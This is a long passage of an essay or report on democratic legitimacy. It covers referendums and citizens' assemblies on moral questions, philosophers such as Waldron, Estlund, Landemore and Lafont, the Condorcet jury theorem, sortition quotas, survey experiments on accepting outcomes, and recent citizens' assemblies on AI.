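Votes have also extended rights. Australians and Swiss people voted for same-sex marriage by wide margins, as the Irish had in 2015. But Swiss voters had approved a ban on face coverings, aimed largely at Muslim women, only six months before their marriage vote, so a country's voters may protect one minority and restrict another in the same year. How they treat a group probably depends more on how familiar and well liked the group is than on the referendum as an institution, which would leave unpopular groups at risk.

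In 1959 two thirds of the Swiss men who voted refused to give women the vote in federal elections, and it was 1971 before two thirds agreed. The men of one small canton, Appenzell Innerrhoden, kept refusing to let women vote in cantonal matters until the Federal Court overruled them in 1990. By then women in most of Europe had been voting for over forty years, usually because a parliament had decided they could.

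Another argument for a vote is that opponents find it harder to keep fighting a law once the country has voted for it. In Australia, former prime minister Tony Abbott had campaigned for no. After 75% of the voters in his own district said yes, he abstained on the bill, and only four members of the lower house voted against it. No serious movement for repeal has appeared since.

But people can come to accept a law that failed to win majority support in a referendum. In Taiwanese government surveys, support for same-sex couples' right to marry rose from 37% in 2018, the year of the referendums, to 60% in 2021, two years after the legislature passed a law that most voters seemed to have opposed. Attitudes were becoming more liberal in many countries, so the law may not explain much of the increase. Still, people saw same-sex couples marry and found that their own marriages carried on as before.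 Fernandez and Rodrik's model would predict growing support for a reform that people had feared mainly because they were unsure of its effects.

Defenders of referendums also point out that parliaments and courts make mistakes. In 2004, Australia's parliament amended the Marriage Act to exclude same-sex couples, with the support of both main parties and without consulting voters. In 1986, the United States Supreme Court upheld a state's power to punish gay sex as a crime, and it did not overturn that ruling until 2003. Courts can be as prejudiced as anyone else, but critics of referendums sometimes compare real voters with an ideal court.

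Slovenia's treatment of the "erased" is a good reason not to give any one institution the last word. In 1992, soon after independence, officials removed about 25,000 people from the register of permanent residents, most of them from other parts of the former Yugoslavia. Many lost their jobs, pensions and right to stay. The Constitutional Court ruled that the removal was unlawful, and parliament passed a law to restore some of them to the register. Opponents forced a referendum on that law in April 2004, and 94.59% of voters rejected it, on a turnout of under a third. Eight years later, the European Court of Human Rights told Slovenia to set up a compensation scheme.

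## What would make the outcome legitimate when people disagree about right and wrong?

A decision is *legitimate* if people who disagree with it ought to accept it anyway. Whether they do accept it is a separate question, which surveys can help answer. In 2018 a third of Irish voters wanted to keep the Eighth Amendment, many of them because they believed that abortion kills a child. The winners needed to give these voters a reason to accept the result that made sense even to someone who thought it was wrong. They couldn't argue that the result was right, because that was what these voters disputed.

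Many philosophers look for legitimacy in the way a country decides. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, describe an old argument over whether political outcomes should be right or fair, and note that a defender of democracy can want both. Others care most about whether the winners have given the losers reasons they can recognise.

### An equal say

In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) imagines a society in which elections and courts work reasonably well and most people take rights seriously but disagree in good faith about what those rights are. They can live with disagreement about the meaning of *Hamlet*, but a hospital has to know whether it may perform an abortion. They therefore need a settlement, by which Waldron means a basis for acting together while they continue to disagree.

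When people disagree about right and wrong, they need a procedure that both sides can accept. A rule that parliament's decision stands unless it violates rights wouldn't help, because people disagree about whether it does. Waldron tests procedures by imagining a citizen who has lost and asks why these people decided instead of her, and why they didn't give more weight to those who agreed with her. Members of a parliament have decent answers, because she had the same vote as everyone else in choosing them and each member's vote counted equally. Nine judges would find both questions much harder to answer.

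In 1952, the mathematician Kenneth May showed that, for a choice between two options, a simple majority is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, always gives a result (possibly a tie), and lets one changed vote break a tie. A 60% threshold doesn't treat the options alike, because it favours the present arrangement. In 2005, 57.7% of voters in British Columbia approved the voting system that the province's citizens' assembly had recommended, but the proposal failed because the government had set a 60% threshold.

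Waldron applies majority voting only to general rules. Passengers in an overcrowded lifeboat shouldn't vote on whom to throw overboard, but they could fairly vote on whether to draw straws or make the oldest leave. By that test, Swiss towns were wrong to vote on individual citizenship applications.

In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011), the philosopher Thomas Christiano (not the AI researcher Paul Christiano) argues that an equal say matters because people disagree about what justice requires, and each has an interest in others taking their judgement seriously. If everyone has an equal say, even those who lose a vote can see that their society treats them as equals.

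The same principle limits what a majority may do. A majority that knowingly takes away someone's core democratic or liberal rights no longer treats that person as an equal, and Christiano thinks its decision then has no authority at all. He gives the example of a legislature that bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. If democratic decisions always had some authority, this one's might outweigh such a small wrong, but he thinks it plainly doesn't.

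On abortion, this limit is hard to apply. One side can say that a ban violates a woman's privacy, which is on Christiano's list of liberal rights, and the other can say that legal abortion denies equality to the unborn. Giving people an equal say requires some agreement about who counts as an equal. Opponents of abortion can object that nobody could vote on behalf of the fetus, and a law on protecting AI systems could face a similar objection. Waldron's best reply is probably that a country has to decide by some procedure, even when people also disagree about the procedure. That is true, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks the vote left out those with the most to lose.

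### Better than a coin

Estlund argues in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* (1997) that people expect a vote to be fair and also to draw on some intelligence about what to do. His reasoning is that no way of choosing between two options is fairer than a coin toss, yet hardly anyone would obey an abortion law chosen that way.

A defender of equal say can answer that a vote, unlike a coin flip, depends on what people think. Christiano's argument survives the comparison because it is about respecting people's judgements, not giving them equal chances. But Estlund can still ask why those judgements deserve respect if they are no better than chance.

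In a later paper, *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer who privately thinks a prisoner is innocent still shouldn't unlock the cell, and a neighbour who thinks an acquitted man is guilty shouldn't punish him. The verdict binds them even if it is wrong, partly because trials tend to get things right. If courts picked verdicts at random, the jailer would have little reason to respect them.

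Estlund argues that this doesn't justify rule by experts, even though they might get more answers right. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Reasonable people disagree about who the moral experts are, so nobody can justify ruling the rest by claiming to be one. To be legitimate, a democratic procedure only needs to do better than chance and better than the other procedures that all reasonable people could accept. Estlund doesn't count a person who thinks their race should rule the others as reasonable, so that person can't veto a procedure.

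The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that many ordinary people can find better answers together than a few clever ones. Her example is the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror knows from his childhood how people handle a switchblade, and another notices the marks of glasses on a witness's nose. Neither is especially clever, but each has seen something the others missed. When a group is too large for everyone to talk together, Landemore would choose a smaller one by lottery to keep this variety of perspectives.

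But the jurors are all trying to answer the same question, whether the defendant did it. Landemore relies on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who assume that everyone can agree which of two solutions is better. Members of an assembly on assisted dying can pool what they know about hospitals, pain and family pressure, but pooling knowledge can't so easily settle whether a doctor may ever end a life.

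### The jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, offered a different reason to trust a crowd. Suppose that an odd number $n$ of people vote on two options, one of which is correct. Each person has the same chance $p$ of choosing it, and one person's being right makes no difference to the chance that another is. The chance that the majority is right is

$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

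The sum covers every case in which more than half of the voters are right. With three voters at $p=0.6$, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. The majority's advantage over a single voter grows quickly as the number of voters increases.

| Chance that each voter is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 99 | Majority of 9,999 |
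|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 55% | 57% | 84% | Almost 100% |
| 51% | 51% | 58% | 98% |
| 40% | 35% | 2% | Almost 0% |

People often remember that adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right when voters are better than chance, but forget that it makes the majority less likely to be right when they are worse than chance. Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989) state both halves of this result, the Condorcet jury theorem. Small groups of barely competent voters also gain little accuracy from majority voting. Estlund says that if 1,000 people are each right 51% of the time, their majority is almost certain to be right, but the formula gives a probability of only about 73%.

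If two million voters in a national referendum were each right 51% of the time, the majority would almost certainly be right, but at 49% it would almost certainly be wrong. Condorcet's jury theorem therefore helps only someone who already knows whether each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and they can't learn that from the result. Goodin and Estlund, in *The Persuasiveness of Democratic Majorities* (2004), point out that if a large electorate splits 60 to 40, the average voter's chance of being right must have been either 60% or 40%. By the same reasoning, voters in Ireland's 2018 abortion referendum were each right either about 66% or about 34% of the time, and which figure someone accepts will depend on whether they supported repeal.

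Ireland's history makes it hard to apply the theorem to moral questions. About two thirds of voters chose to put the Eighth Amendment into the constitution in 1983, and about two thirds chose to remove it in 2018. If one answer was correct throughout, one of those large majorities was wrong. Few people on either side think the right answer about the moral status of a fetus changed along with Irish society.

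### Can moral questions meet its conditions?

*Independence* is hard to get even when voters never speak to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that shared evidence, a shared language and even a hot room can push many people towards the same mistake. Suppose 99 people hear the same witnesses, and the evidence points the right way on three questions out of four. Each person is right 70% of the time when the evidence points the right way and 30% of the time when it doesn't, which averages to 60%. If their votes were independent, the majority would be right 98% of the time. Here it is right only 75% of the time, because nearly every majority gets the answer wrong when the evidence is misleading. Adding members will never raise it above 75%.

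All the members of Ireland's Assembly heard the same 25 experts. If Senator Mullen was right that the choice of experts was slanted, doubling the membership would not have helped, but hearing a few different witnesses might have. A single AI adviser that everyone consulted would create the same problem.

Discussion makes members' judgments less independent, because they share mistakes as well as information, but it also tends to leave each member better informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy conjectures that the gain in information usually outweighs the loss of independence, except when a group shares misleading evidence or follows a bad leader.

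*Competence* means doing better than chance. Estlund points out that people could easily do worse than a coin, since a coin has no prejudices. In a racist society, most voters could be wrong about race almost every time. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann mention the clever reply that people who learned they were usually wrong could reverse all their judgements and become usually right. But they would first have to find out, and a voter who is wrong about the moral status of a fetus may never get the kind of correction a weather forecaster gets by seeing the next day whether it rained.

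The theorem requires that a correct answer exist and that voters be looking for it. Waldron thinks there can be a truth about rights even when people disagree deeply about them, and some people find this easier to believe about slavery than about assisted dying. The theorem could work with standards that a society had already built up, as long as the vote itself didn't create them, so it doesn't require moral facts independent of people.

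Voters also have to be answering the same question. Dietrich and Spiekermann, following Landemore, compare different ways to ask about Britain's membership of the European Union. Voters can be asked which option they prefer, or they can be asked whether membership is better, or better for Britain, which calls for a judgement that could be right or wrong. On assisted dying, one person may vote on what they would want for themselves and another on what would be safe for frail strangers, so they can give different answers without either being mistaken.

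The original Condorcet jury theorem covers only votes between two options, but members of Ireland's Assembly chose between several time limits for abortion. List and Goodin extended the theorem to such cases. Their version requires only that each voter be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one, even if they usually choose a wrong one. The correct option still has to be on the ballot.

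The theorem therefore gives very little support to a majority's view of right and wrong. It is more useful for factual questions within a moral dispute, such as whether patients abroad have asked to die because of pressure from relatives. Estlund doesn't rely on the theorem, and expects ordinary discussion to make democracy modestly better than chance. That seems plausible, but nobody can measure it for moral decisions without first assuming which were correct.

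### Reasons the other side can recognise

In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argue that people who make laws for one another owe each other reasons that others who also want fair terms could accept. Neither a coin toss nor a vote count can provide such reasons. A bishop who opposes assisted dying because God forbids it hasn't given an atheist a reason of this kind. If the bishop says that frail patients will feel pressure to die, the atheist may disagree, but it is a reason an atheist could accept.

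Religious citizens can fairly complain that this puts a heavier burden on them than on others, since they have to translate their deepest reason and atheists don't. Estlund defends a similar limit by saying that even if the pope knows God's will, that doesn't permit anyone to coerce atheists in its name. A believer might answer that laws based on atheists' assumptions also coerce people who don't share those assumptions.

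Exchanging reasons won't always bring agreement. Gutmann and Thompson treat abortion as a dispute in which both sides can meet their standard and still disagree, because each can see why life and a woman's control of her body matter. They ask each side to reject no more of the other's position than it has to. For example, supporters and opponents of abortion could both back more help for poor women who want to have the child. France did something like this when its parliament passed a separate palliative care bill almost unanimously, and when its judges exempted pharmacists from supplying the lethal substance for assisted dying.

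Parliaments can also exchange reasons well. Waldron praises a 1966 debate in the British House of Commons on a bill to liberalise abortion, which fills about a hundred pages. Members with opposing views discussed the status of the fetus, the situation of pregnant women and what the law could achieve. Even opponents who knew they would lose praised how others had listened to them. Waldron finds only a couple of paragraphs on the moral importance of reproductive rights in the US Supreme Court's fifty-page opinion in *Roe v. Wade*. The Commons debate is a good example of losers getting a proper hearing, but we can't judge how parliaments usually behave from one debate that Waldron picked, in which the parties had let their members vote freely.

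### Lafont's objection to assemblies

The philosopher Lafont (2017) argues in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* that giving assemblies the power to decide would make a political system less legitimate. Assemblies still seem well suited to giving reasons, since their members spend weeks mostly doing that.

On the first day, the members of a citizens' assembly resemble the public. They then hear evidence that most people never hear, and some change their minds, so the more they learn, the less they resemble the people they are supposed to represent. If they come to disagree with the public, people outside have no obvious reason to regard the members' view as their own, because they didn't choose the members, can't vote them out and haven't followed the reasoning. If they obeyed anyway, they would be showing what Lafont calls *blind deference*.

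The objection applies even if the assembly is right. Lafont thinks citizens should be able to see the laws they live under as justified, and being told that 99 strangers were convinced doesn't enable them to do so.

Landemore draws the opposite conclusion in *Open Democracy* (2020) and would give randomly chosen assemblies the power to make law. Everyone would have an equal chance of a seat, the assemblies would work in public, and citizens who disliked a law could force a referendum by collecting signatures. People already live under laws made by parliaments whose debates they have never followed.

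Lafont can reply that voters at least choose their representatives and can remove them. This difference is real but smaller on moral questions, which parties often leave out of their manifestos. In 2016, an Irish voter who cared about abortion could learn very little about the issue from the two largest parties' programmes.

An equal chance of a seat also gives people much less than an equal say. Some defenders of assemblies want many more of them so that more people could serve. Ireland had about 3.4 million registered voters in 2018. Giving each voter one seat in sixty years would take more than 500 assemblies of 99 people every year.

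James Fishkin, the political scientist who developed deliberative polls, makes the weaker claim that the result of a good poll has "recommending force" because it shows what the public would think if it had time and balanced information. Citizens and politicians have a reason to take the result seriously but no duty to obey it. Since 2017 Mongolian law has required a deliberative poll before parliament amends the constitution, but parliament still decides. Fishkin and Bruce Ackerman also proposed a national holiday, *Deliberation Day*, on which all voters could discuss an election in small groups. That would answer Lafont's objection directly, but no country has tried it.

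Lafont also sees a difficulty with holding a referendum after the assembly, which seems a simpler answer because voters can reject the advice. If voters don't know the assembly's reasons, they will decide on the same uninformed opinions that the assembly was meant to improve on, and its benefits may be lost.

That goes too far, because an assembly can improve the proposal on the ballot even for voters who have never heard of it, and a campaign can teach them some of what its members learned. But the Irish votes of 2024 partly support Lafont, since fewer than half of the voters in one survey knew that an assembly on gender equality had taken place. A referendum also still requires some deference, because voters can reject the proposal but can't change the question that the assembly and the government give them.

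Lafont still sees a use for assemblies. According to a summary of Lafont's 2020 book, *Democracy without Shortcuts*, they should speak mainly to the public rather than to politicians, and help people sort through false claims and weak arguments. An assembly that disagreed with the majority would then start a public debate rather than settle the question.

### Binding, correct and final

Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that a citizen who lost a properly conducted vote should conclude that they had been mistaken about what the community willed. Estlund rejects this, arguing that the losers may have to obey the law but don't have to change their minds about it.

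Estlund supports this with a thought experiment about a deck of 1,000 cards, each with a moral statement on it. You know that 999 of the statements are true. You draw the statement that assisted suicide is sometimes permissible, a question on which you have no strong view. Estlund thinks you could accept that the statement is almost certainly true and still not share the judgement, because the card hasn't made the act seem permissible to you. He needs only the weaker claim that a reasonable person could refuse to share it, even though many people would say that odds of 999 to 1 are a good reason to believe it. No vote is nearly as reliable as those cards anyway.

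A voter can consistently say that abortion should be illegal and that the state should carry out the vote that legalised it. The philosopher Richard Wollheim called this a paradox of democracy. Waldron replies that it arises for anyone who has one view about what to do and another about how to decide when people disagree. A monarchist, for example, can think the king has made a mistake and still think the king's decision should be carried out.

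A decision can also bind people now and stay open to challenge later, which is how Gutmann and Thompson describe democratic decisions in *Why Deliberative Democracy?* (2004). Estlund wants legal protection for dissent partly because it gives the public a chance to find and correct its errors. That chance means little unless the losers have a practical way to reopen the question. Irish voters who opposed the Eighth Amendment in 1983 were free to campaign against it, but parliament took 35 years to offer a referendum on repeal. By then nobody under about 52 had been old enough to vote on adopting the amendment, so the equal say voters had in 1983 was a poor reason for these younger people to accept it.

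A permanent transfer of public decisions to AI would go much further. The people voting for it would use their equal say to deny an equal say to everyone who came later, and nobody could vote to reverse the transfer if it proved to be a mistake.

### What each view requires

Waldron defends elected parliaments, not referendums, and values the hearings and repeated votes that referendums lack. The table extends his argument to referendums because they offer a disappointed citizen an even simpler answer to "Why not me?" The table's other entries also apply general principles to particular institutions.

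| View | Assembly alone | Vote alone | Assembly, then a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal say (Waldron, Christiano) | It may advise, but a chance of a seat is not a say | Everyone can vote, a simple majority decides, and core rights stay intact | Voters have the last word, and the assembly hasn't removed options that many of them want |
| Better answers (Estlund, Landemore) | Members are varied and hear evidence from rival sources | Voters know enough to do better than chance | The assembly's evidence reaches voters in time |
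| Mutual justification (Gutmann and Thompson) | The report gives reasons to the losing side and looks for common ground | Campaigners and ministers give those reasons, since a ballot paper can't | The government explains any changes to the proposal, and people can reopen the decision |
| Public endorsement (Lafont) | It informs and challenges the public but doesn't decide | A wide public debate comes first | Voters have had a real chance to weigh the assembly's arguments |

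An assembly followed by a vote can satisfy all four views, but only if the organisers put nearly as much effort into the public as into the assembly's members. It is also the hardest option to get right, because a biased assembly, a misleading question or a rushed campaign could each undermine it.

If voters reject an assembly's advice, these theorists mostly agree on what should happen next. Waldron and Christiano would let the vote stand because everyone had a say in it. Estlund could agree even if the assembly was more likely to be right, since knowing better doesn't give anyone authority over others. Gutmann and Thompson would let the assembly's supporters try again with better arguments. British Columbia held a second vote in 2009 on the voting system its assembly had proposed, and support fell to 39%.

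## Who gets chosen for an assembly, and does everyone else accept its advice?

Citizens' assemblies invite people by lot, but most of them ignore the invitation. About 7% of those invited to British Columbia's assembly on voting agreed to attend, as did about 3% of those invited to the G1000, a Belgian assembly held in 2011. The members come from these volunteers, who may differ from everyone else in ways that matter to the question, so an assembly may not be the small version of the country that people often say it is.

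### Two lotteries

The first lottery, for invitations, has to be practical as well as fair. For Germany's assembly on nutrition, organisers wanted to send 20,000 letters to people in no more than 80 municipalities while giving every resident the same chance of receiving one, according to *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025). A computer program usually runs the second lottery, which picks members from the volunteers to fit quotas.

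The quotas make it impossible to give every volunteer the same chance. Suppose that half of a country's adults have a degree, but 800 of 1,000 volunteers do. To match the population, a 100-seat assembly will take 50 of the 800 graduates (about 6%) and 50 of the 200 non-graduates (25%). *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2025) points out that very unequal chances are unfair and tempt people to cheat. In this example, a graduate who claimed not to have a degree would be four times as likely to get in.

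Researchers have written programs that make volunteers' chances of selection as equal as the quotas allow. But *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) notes that these programs may choose among only a few possible panels, so that some volunteers nearly always get in together. It proposes spreading the lottery as widely as possible over all the panels that meet the quotas. This would leave organisers no discretion that anyone could suspect them of abusing.

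### A bias that quotas leave in place

Neither lottery corrects for the opinions of people who never reply. Imagine a country that is evenly divided on legalising assisted dying. Half of its adults are under 50, and 70% of them support the change, compared with 30% of older people. Organisers invite 20,000 people, and 4% of supporters accept, compared with 2% of opponents. The organisers then fill 100 seats at random, half from each age group.

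| Group | Invited | Volunteered | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, for | 7,000 | 280 | 41 |
| Under 50, against | 3,000 | 60 | 9 |
| 50 or over, for | 3,000 | 120 | 23 |
| 50 or over, against | 7,000 | 140 | 27 |

The assembly has 64 supporters and 36 opponents. Without the age quota it would have had about 67 supporters, so the quota hardly helped. The quota brought in enough older people, but they weren't typical of their age group, since 46% of the older volunteers support the change. Adding quotas for sex or region would help only as far as those traits predict people's views.

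Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, tested how well quotas on some traits balance a panel on another trait. They simulated 40-member panels from 1,151 people in the UK and compared each panel's concern about climate change with that of the whole group. Without quotas, matching the group exactly would have required giving an average of 3.8 of the 40 seats to people with a different level of concern. Quotas on seven demographic traits left that figure at 3.8, and adding a quota on party reduced it only to 3.6, even though party and climate concern are related. A quota on climate concern itself reduced it to 1.4.

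These errors came from chance alone, because the researchers compared each panel with the people they had drawn it from. When one side is keener to volunteer, errors tend to favour that side. This may have happened in Ireland's abortion Assembly, where opponents of change were scarce from the start.

### Should organisers set quotas on opinion?

In the imaginary country, organisers could reserve 50 seats for each side. Some real assemblies have tried something similar. *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026) describes a panel in the Manchester area whose recruiters balanced members by political views and concern about climate change, as well as by the usual traits. It adds that most assemblies have not selected on political views and have been politically unbalanced as a result.

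Organisers can't check a volunteer's opinion the way they can check their age. With 50 seats reserved for each side, a supporter of assisted dying who pretended to be an opponent would double their chance of getting in, and would take a seat from the other side. Someone also has to decide the right proportions, and on abortion, a poll about repealing a constitutional clause would produce different quotas from a poll about a twelve-week limit. Members who know they hold an "against" seat may feel obliged to stay against, which leaves little point in deliberating. Even with quotas, the opponents who volunteer may differ from those who don't, who could be more religious or trust the state less.

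Even so, an opinion quota seems worth having on a moral question. Organisers can take the proportions from a national survey, ask volunteers the same question, mixed in with several others so that they don't know which one affects selection, and never tell members which quota they filled. The resulting assembly would be imperfect, but probably much better than one with an unmeasured 14-point bias.

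### When members drop out

A balanced panel can become unbalanced if members drop out before the first meeting. In *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) examined records from 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada and found that young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, and people with insecure housing or little education dropped out more often than others. When childcare falls through, for example, people with little money have a harder time replacing it.

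Organisers often keep alternates on standby, but must choose them before knowing who will drop out. Some select a duplicate panel and pay everyone to attend the first day. Assos and colleagues instead use past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out. Their program simulates 300 sets of dropouts and picks the alternates who would best restore the quotas across all of them. In simulations where the estimates were exactly right, a group of alternates half the size of the panel restored the quotas as well as choosing replacements freely from all the remaining volunteers.

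The method did less well on the people who actually dropped out of three American assemblies. In two of them, a simpler version that gave every member the same chance of dropping out did better, although one of those two had only one dropout. The researchers' dropout estimates were probably poor because they came from patchy records.

The program also doesn't use a lottery, so some volunteers are certain to become alternates and others have no chance. Gambhir and colleagues avoid this by choosing a slightly larger panel at random, within limits on each volunteer's chance of selection. Their method also accounts for members dropping out together, for instance because of bad weather.

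Both methods deal with people who don't turn up at the start. On a moral question, members might also leave halfway because they feel outnumbered, and a replacement of the same age and sex might not share their opinion. The Manchester panel recruited seven people partway through to fill the specific gaps that departing members had left. This is better when opinion is one of the quotas, although newcomers will have missed some of the evidence.

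### Whom do people want to represent them?

People outside an assembly may not judge it by the traits that organisers balance. Kalayci and colleagues repeatedly asked their 1,151 respondents which of two invented people would better represent them in an assembly. Each profile listed gender, age group, type of area, ethnicity, disability status, education and region. Profiles for a general assembly also listed political party, and those for a climate assembly listed level of concern about climate change. Each trait generally had a 50% chance of matching the respondent's own, so the researchers could measure how much a mismatch mattered. In a second survey, 576 people saw climate assembly profiles that listed both party and level of concern.

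Party mattered most in the general assembly. The study's figures imply that when only one of the two candidates shared a respondent's party, the respondent chose that candidate about 77% of the time. In the climate assembly, climate concern mattered most when the candidates' profiles left out party. When the profiles included both, party mattered most and climate concern came second, ahead of every demographic trait. Age and gender also had some effect. In the general assembly, people aged 16 to 29 were 21 percentage points less likely to choose a candidate from another age group, and women cared more than men about a candidate's gender.

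These results may exaggerate how much people want representatives like themselves, because the question asked for someone with a similar background, experiences and concerns. Respondents also judged individuals rather than a whole assembly, so someone who would pick a fellow Labour voter may still want Conservatives in the assembly. When the researchers asked what else mattered, respondents most often suggested qualities such as listening and openness, which 27 people mentioned. One respondent wrote, "I couldn't care less about my representative's background", and wanted only someone who shared their views.

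### Do people accept advice they dislike?

Acceptance matters most among people who disagree with the decision, since the winners tend to think any process was fair. In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) asked 1,309 Irish adults whether Ireland should pay every adult a basic income of €200 a week, then described to each person an imaginary decision that went against their answer. They randomly varied whether an assembly had advised on the question, which side it took, and whether parliament or the voters made the final decision. The table gives average scores out of 10, calculated from the study's results.

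| How the decision was made | Fairness | Willingness to accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, no assembly | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Parliament followed an assembly | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Parliament overruled an assembly | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Referendum, no assembly | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Voters followed an assembly | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Voters overruled an assembly | 6.9 | 7.0 |

When parliament followed an assembly's advice, people who disagreed with the decision were 0.8 points more willing to accept it, even though the assembly had also disagreed with them. When parliament overruled an assembly that had sided with them, they were no more willing to accept the decision than if there had been no assembly.

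A referendum made a bigger difference. When an assembly was overruled, people on the losing side accepted the decision much more readily if voters had made it (7.0) than if parliament had (5.6). But a referendum raised acceptance by nearly as much when there had been no assembly, so it didn't specifically make up for ignoring one. If a government is going to hold a referendum anyway, an assembly beforehand seems to add only 0.2 or 0.3 points of acceptance, which could easily be chance. The main reasons to hold the assembly would then be to improve the proposal and inform voters. The benefits of involving citizens were also largely confined to people who distrust politicians.

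Ignoring an assembly may do more harm than the Irish experiment suggests. In *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, Van Dijk and Lefevere found in an experiment with 3,102 Belgians that political support was lower when the government rejected an assembly's recommendations than when it had never asked for any. The two experiments measured somewhat different things, since people can accept a decision and still think less of the politicians who made it.

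Everyone in the Irish experiment lost, so it can't show how much losing itself lowers acceptance. In 2019, researchers in another Irish experiment randomly assigned 2,146 people to the winning or losing side in each of three referendums. Acceptance fell with each loss, and people who lost all three also thought less of the political system as a whole. A religious minority that loses on marriage, then abortion, then assisted dying might react the same way.

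### Does it help to know who the members were?

People are more willing to accept advice from assembly members who seem like them. In 2019, researchers told 1,018 people in Northern Ireland about a one-day assembly of 49 citizens on whether the region should stay in the United Kingdom. For each extra point people gave on an 11-point scale of how much the members seemed "like me", their willingness to accept the outcome was slightly more than half a point higher. The assembly had favoured staying, but people who wanted to stay were no more willing to accept this than people who didn't. However, the assembly had no power, so accepting its view had no practical consequences. The link between resemblance and acceptance also only partly answers Lafont's objection about blind deference, since people can feel that the members resemble them without knowing any of the members' reasons.

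Describing the lottery doesn't seem to produce this feeling on its own. In *Mini-Publics and the Wider Public*, Pow varied how an assembly in Northern Ireland chose its members and found no overall effect on its perceived legitimacy. In *Public trust in advisory mini-publics*, Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä (2025) gave 2,992 Finns different descriptions of a real citizens' jury on climate policy. Explaining how the organisers had chosen a representative group made people more likely to believe the jury could reflect diverse views, but didn't raise their overall trust.

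Reading one of the jury's recommendations, for cheaper climate-friendly food, did raise trust, by about a third of a point out of 10. Himmelroos and colleagues call this a very large effect that explains over half of the variation in trust, but their own figures show that everything they varied together explained only about 1%. They had also picked a recommendation that few people would mind, because it ruled out artificially raising the price of any food.

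Learning that an assembly's members are unrepresentative has a clearer effect. In a 2022 Irish experiment on basic income, 1,308 people again faced a parliamentary decision that went against them. An assembly that closely mirrored the population raised their acceptance by the equivalent of 1.7 points out of 10. If the assembly overrepresented the other side by 5 percentage points, the gain fell by about half, and at 20 percentage points it disappeared. The imaginary assembly on assisted dying, with its 14-point bias, would fall between the two. Few members of the public learn about such a bias, but campaigners who lose have a strong reason to publicise it.

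### Would the results be the same for a moral question?

These experiments dealt with basic income, climate policy and the constitutional status of Northern Ireland, not with abortion, assisted dying or anything similar. Northern Ireland's status is probably the closest to those issues because it involves people's identity. In the experiment by Germann and colleagues, assemblies and referendums had similar effects on people with strong and weak opinions about basic income. That is a modest reason to expect the same on moral questions, though people can feel strongly about basic income without thinking that the other side permits killing.

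Research on moral conviction is less encouraging. Linda Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen surveyed Americans in 2000 about Elián González, a six-year-old whose relatives in Miami wanted to keep him from returning to his father in Cuba. People with strong moral convictions about the case judged the outcome mainly by whether it matched what they wanted. Their earlier views of the authorities' fairness made little difference. Courts and officials made the decision, however, not an assembly.

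People who take part in an assembly may find it easier to accept losing. Blais, Daoust and colleagues studied about 100 people who met in June 2023 in *Losers' consent in a deliberative assembly*. The National Civic League's *Why Even the "Losers" Embraced the Outcome* reports that members who didn't get their way still accepted the result. Most opponents of assisted dying in the French convention also seem to have approved its final report, but they had spent 27 days with the people who outvoted them and had written their own part of the report.

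## Could an assembly and a referendum settle value questions about AI?

No country appears to have put either of the two test questions to a citizens' assembly or a referendum. Assemblies on AI have so far worked mainly on policy areas such as jobs, education and data protection.

### Assemblies on AI so far

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for four days at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 people, of whom 734 answered a survey on AI and 177 offered to attend. The members chose their own topics and agreed on 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, a label for work made by humans, and a tax on companies whose AI causes lasting job losses.

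None of the proposals deals with either test question, but the preamble comes close to both. Members did not want AI to make decisions in their place, and called for limits on how far AI systems can decide on their own. They also urged people not to humanise AI. However, members made these remarks spontaneously at the end. The expert talks had covered how AI works, what resources it needs and how to regulate it, and members never voted on whether an AI system could have interests of its own.

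Members viewed AI more favourably after the assembly than before it. An AI research centre hosted the assembly and one of its professors gave the opening lecture, so a critic could suspect bias, although members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11.

An assembly of 40 residents of Snohomish County, Washington, made 35 recommendations on AI. A county can decide how its own offices use AI, but both test questions are largely beyond its powers because it can't change state property law or hand over decisions that belong to the state or federal government.

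Ireland has come closer to a national assembly. The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *National Youth Assembly on Artificial Intelligence Report* describes an assembly of young people that made recommendations to a minister. In December 2025 a parliamentary committee on AI called for a citizens' assembly, one of 85 recommendations in its first report, according to RTÉ's *Committee calls for 'immediate, coordinated, all-of-Government approach' to AI*. SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* summarises the proposed assembly's purpose as public dialogue and "democratic input on AI policy and ethics", so its scope would at least include moral questions.

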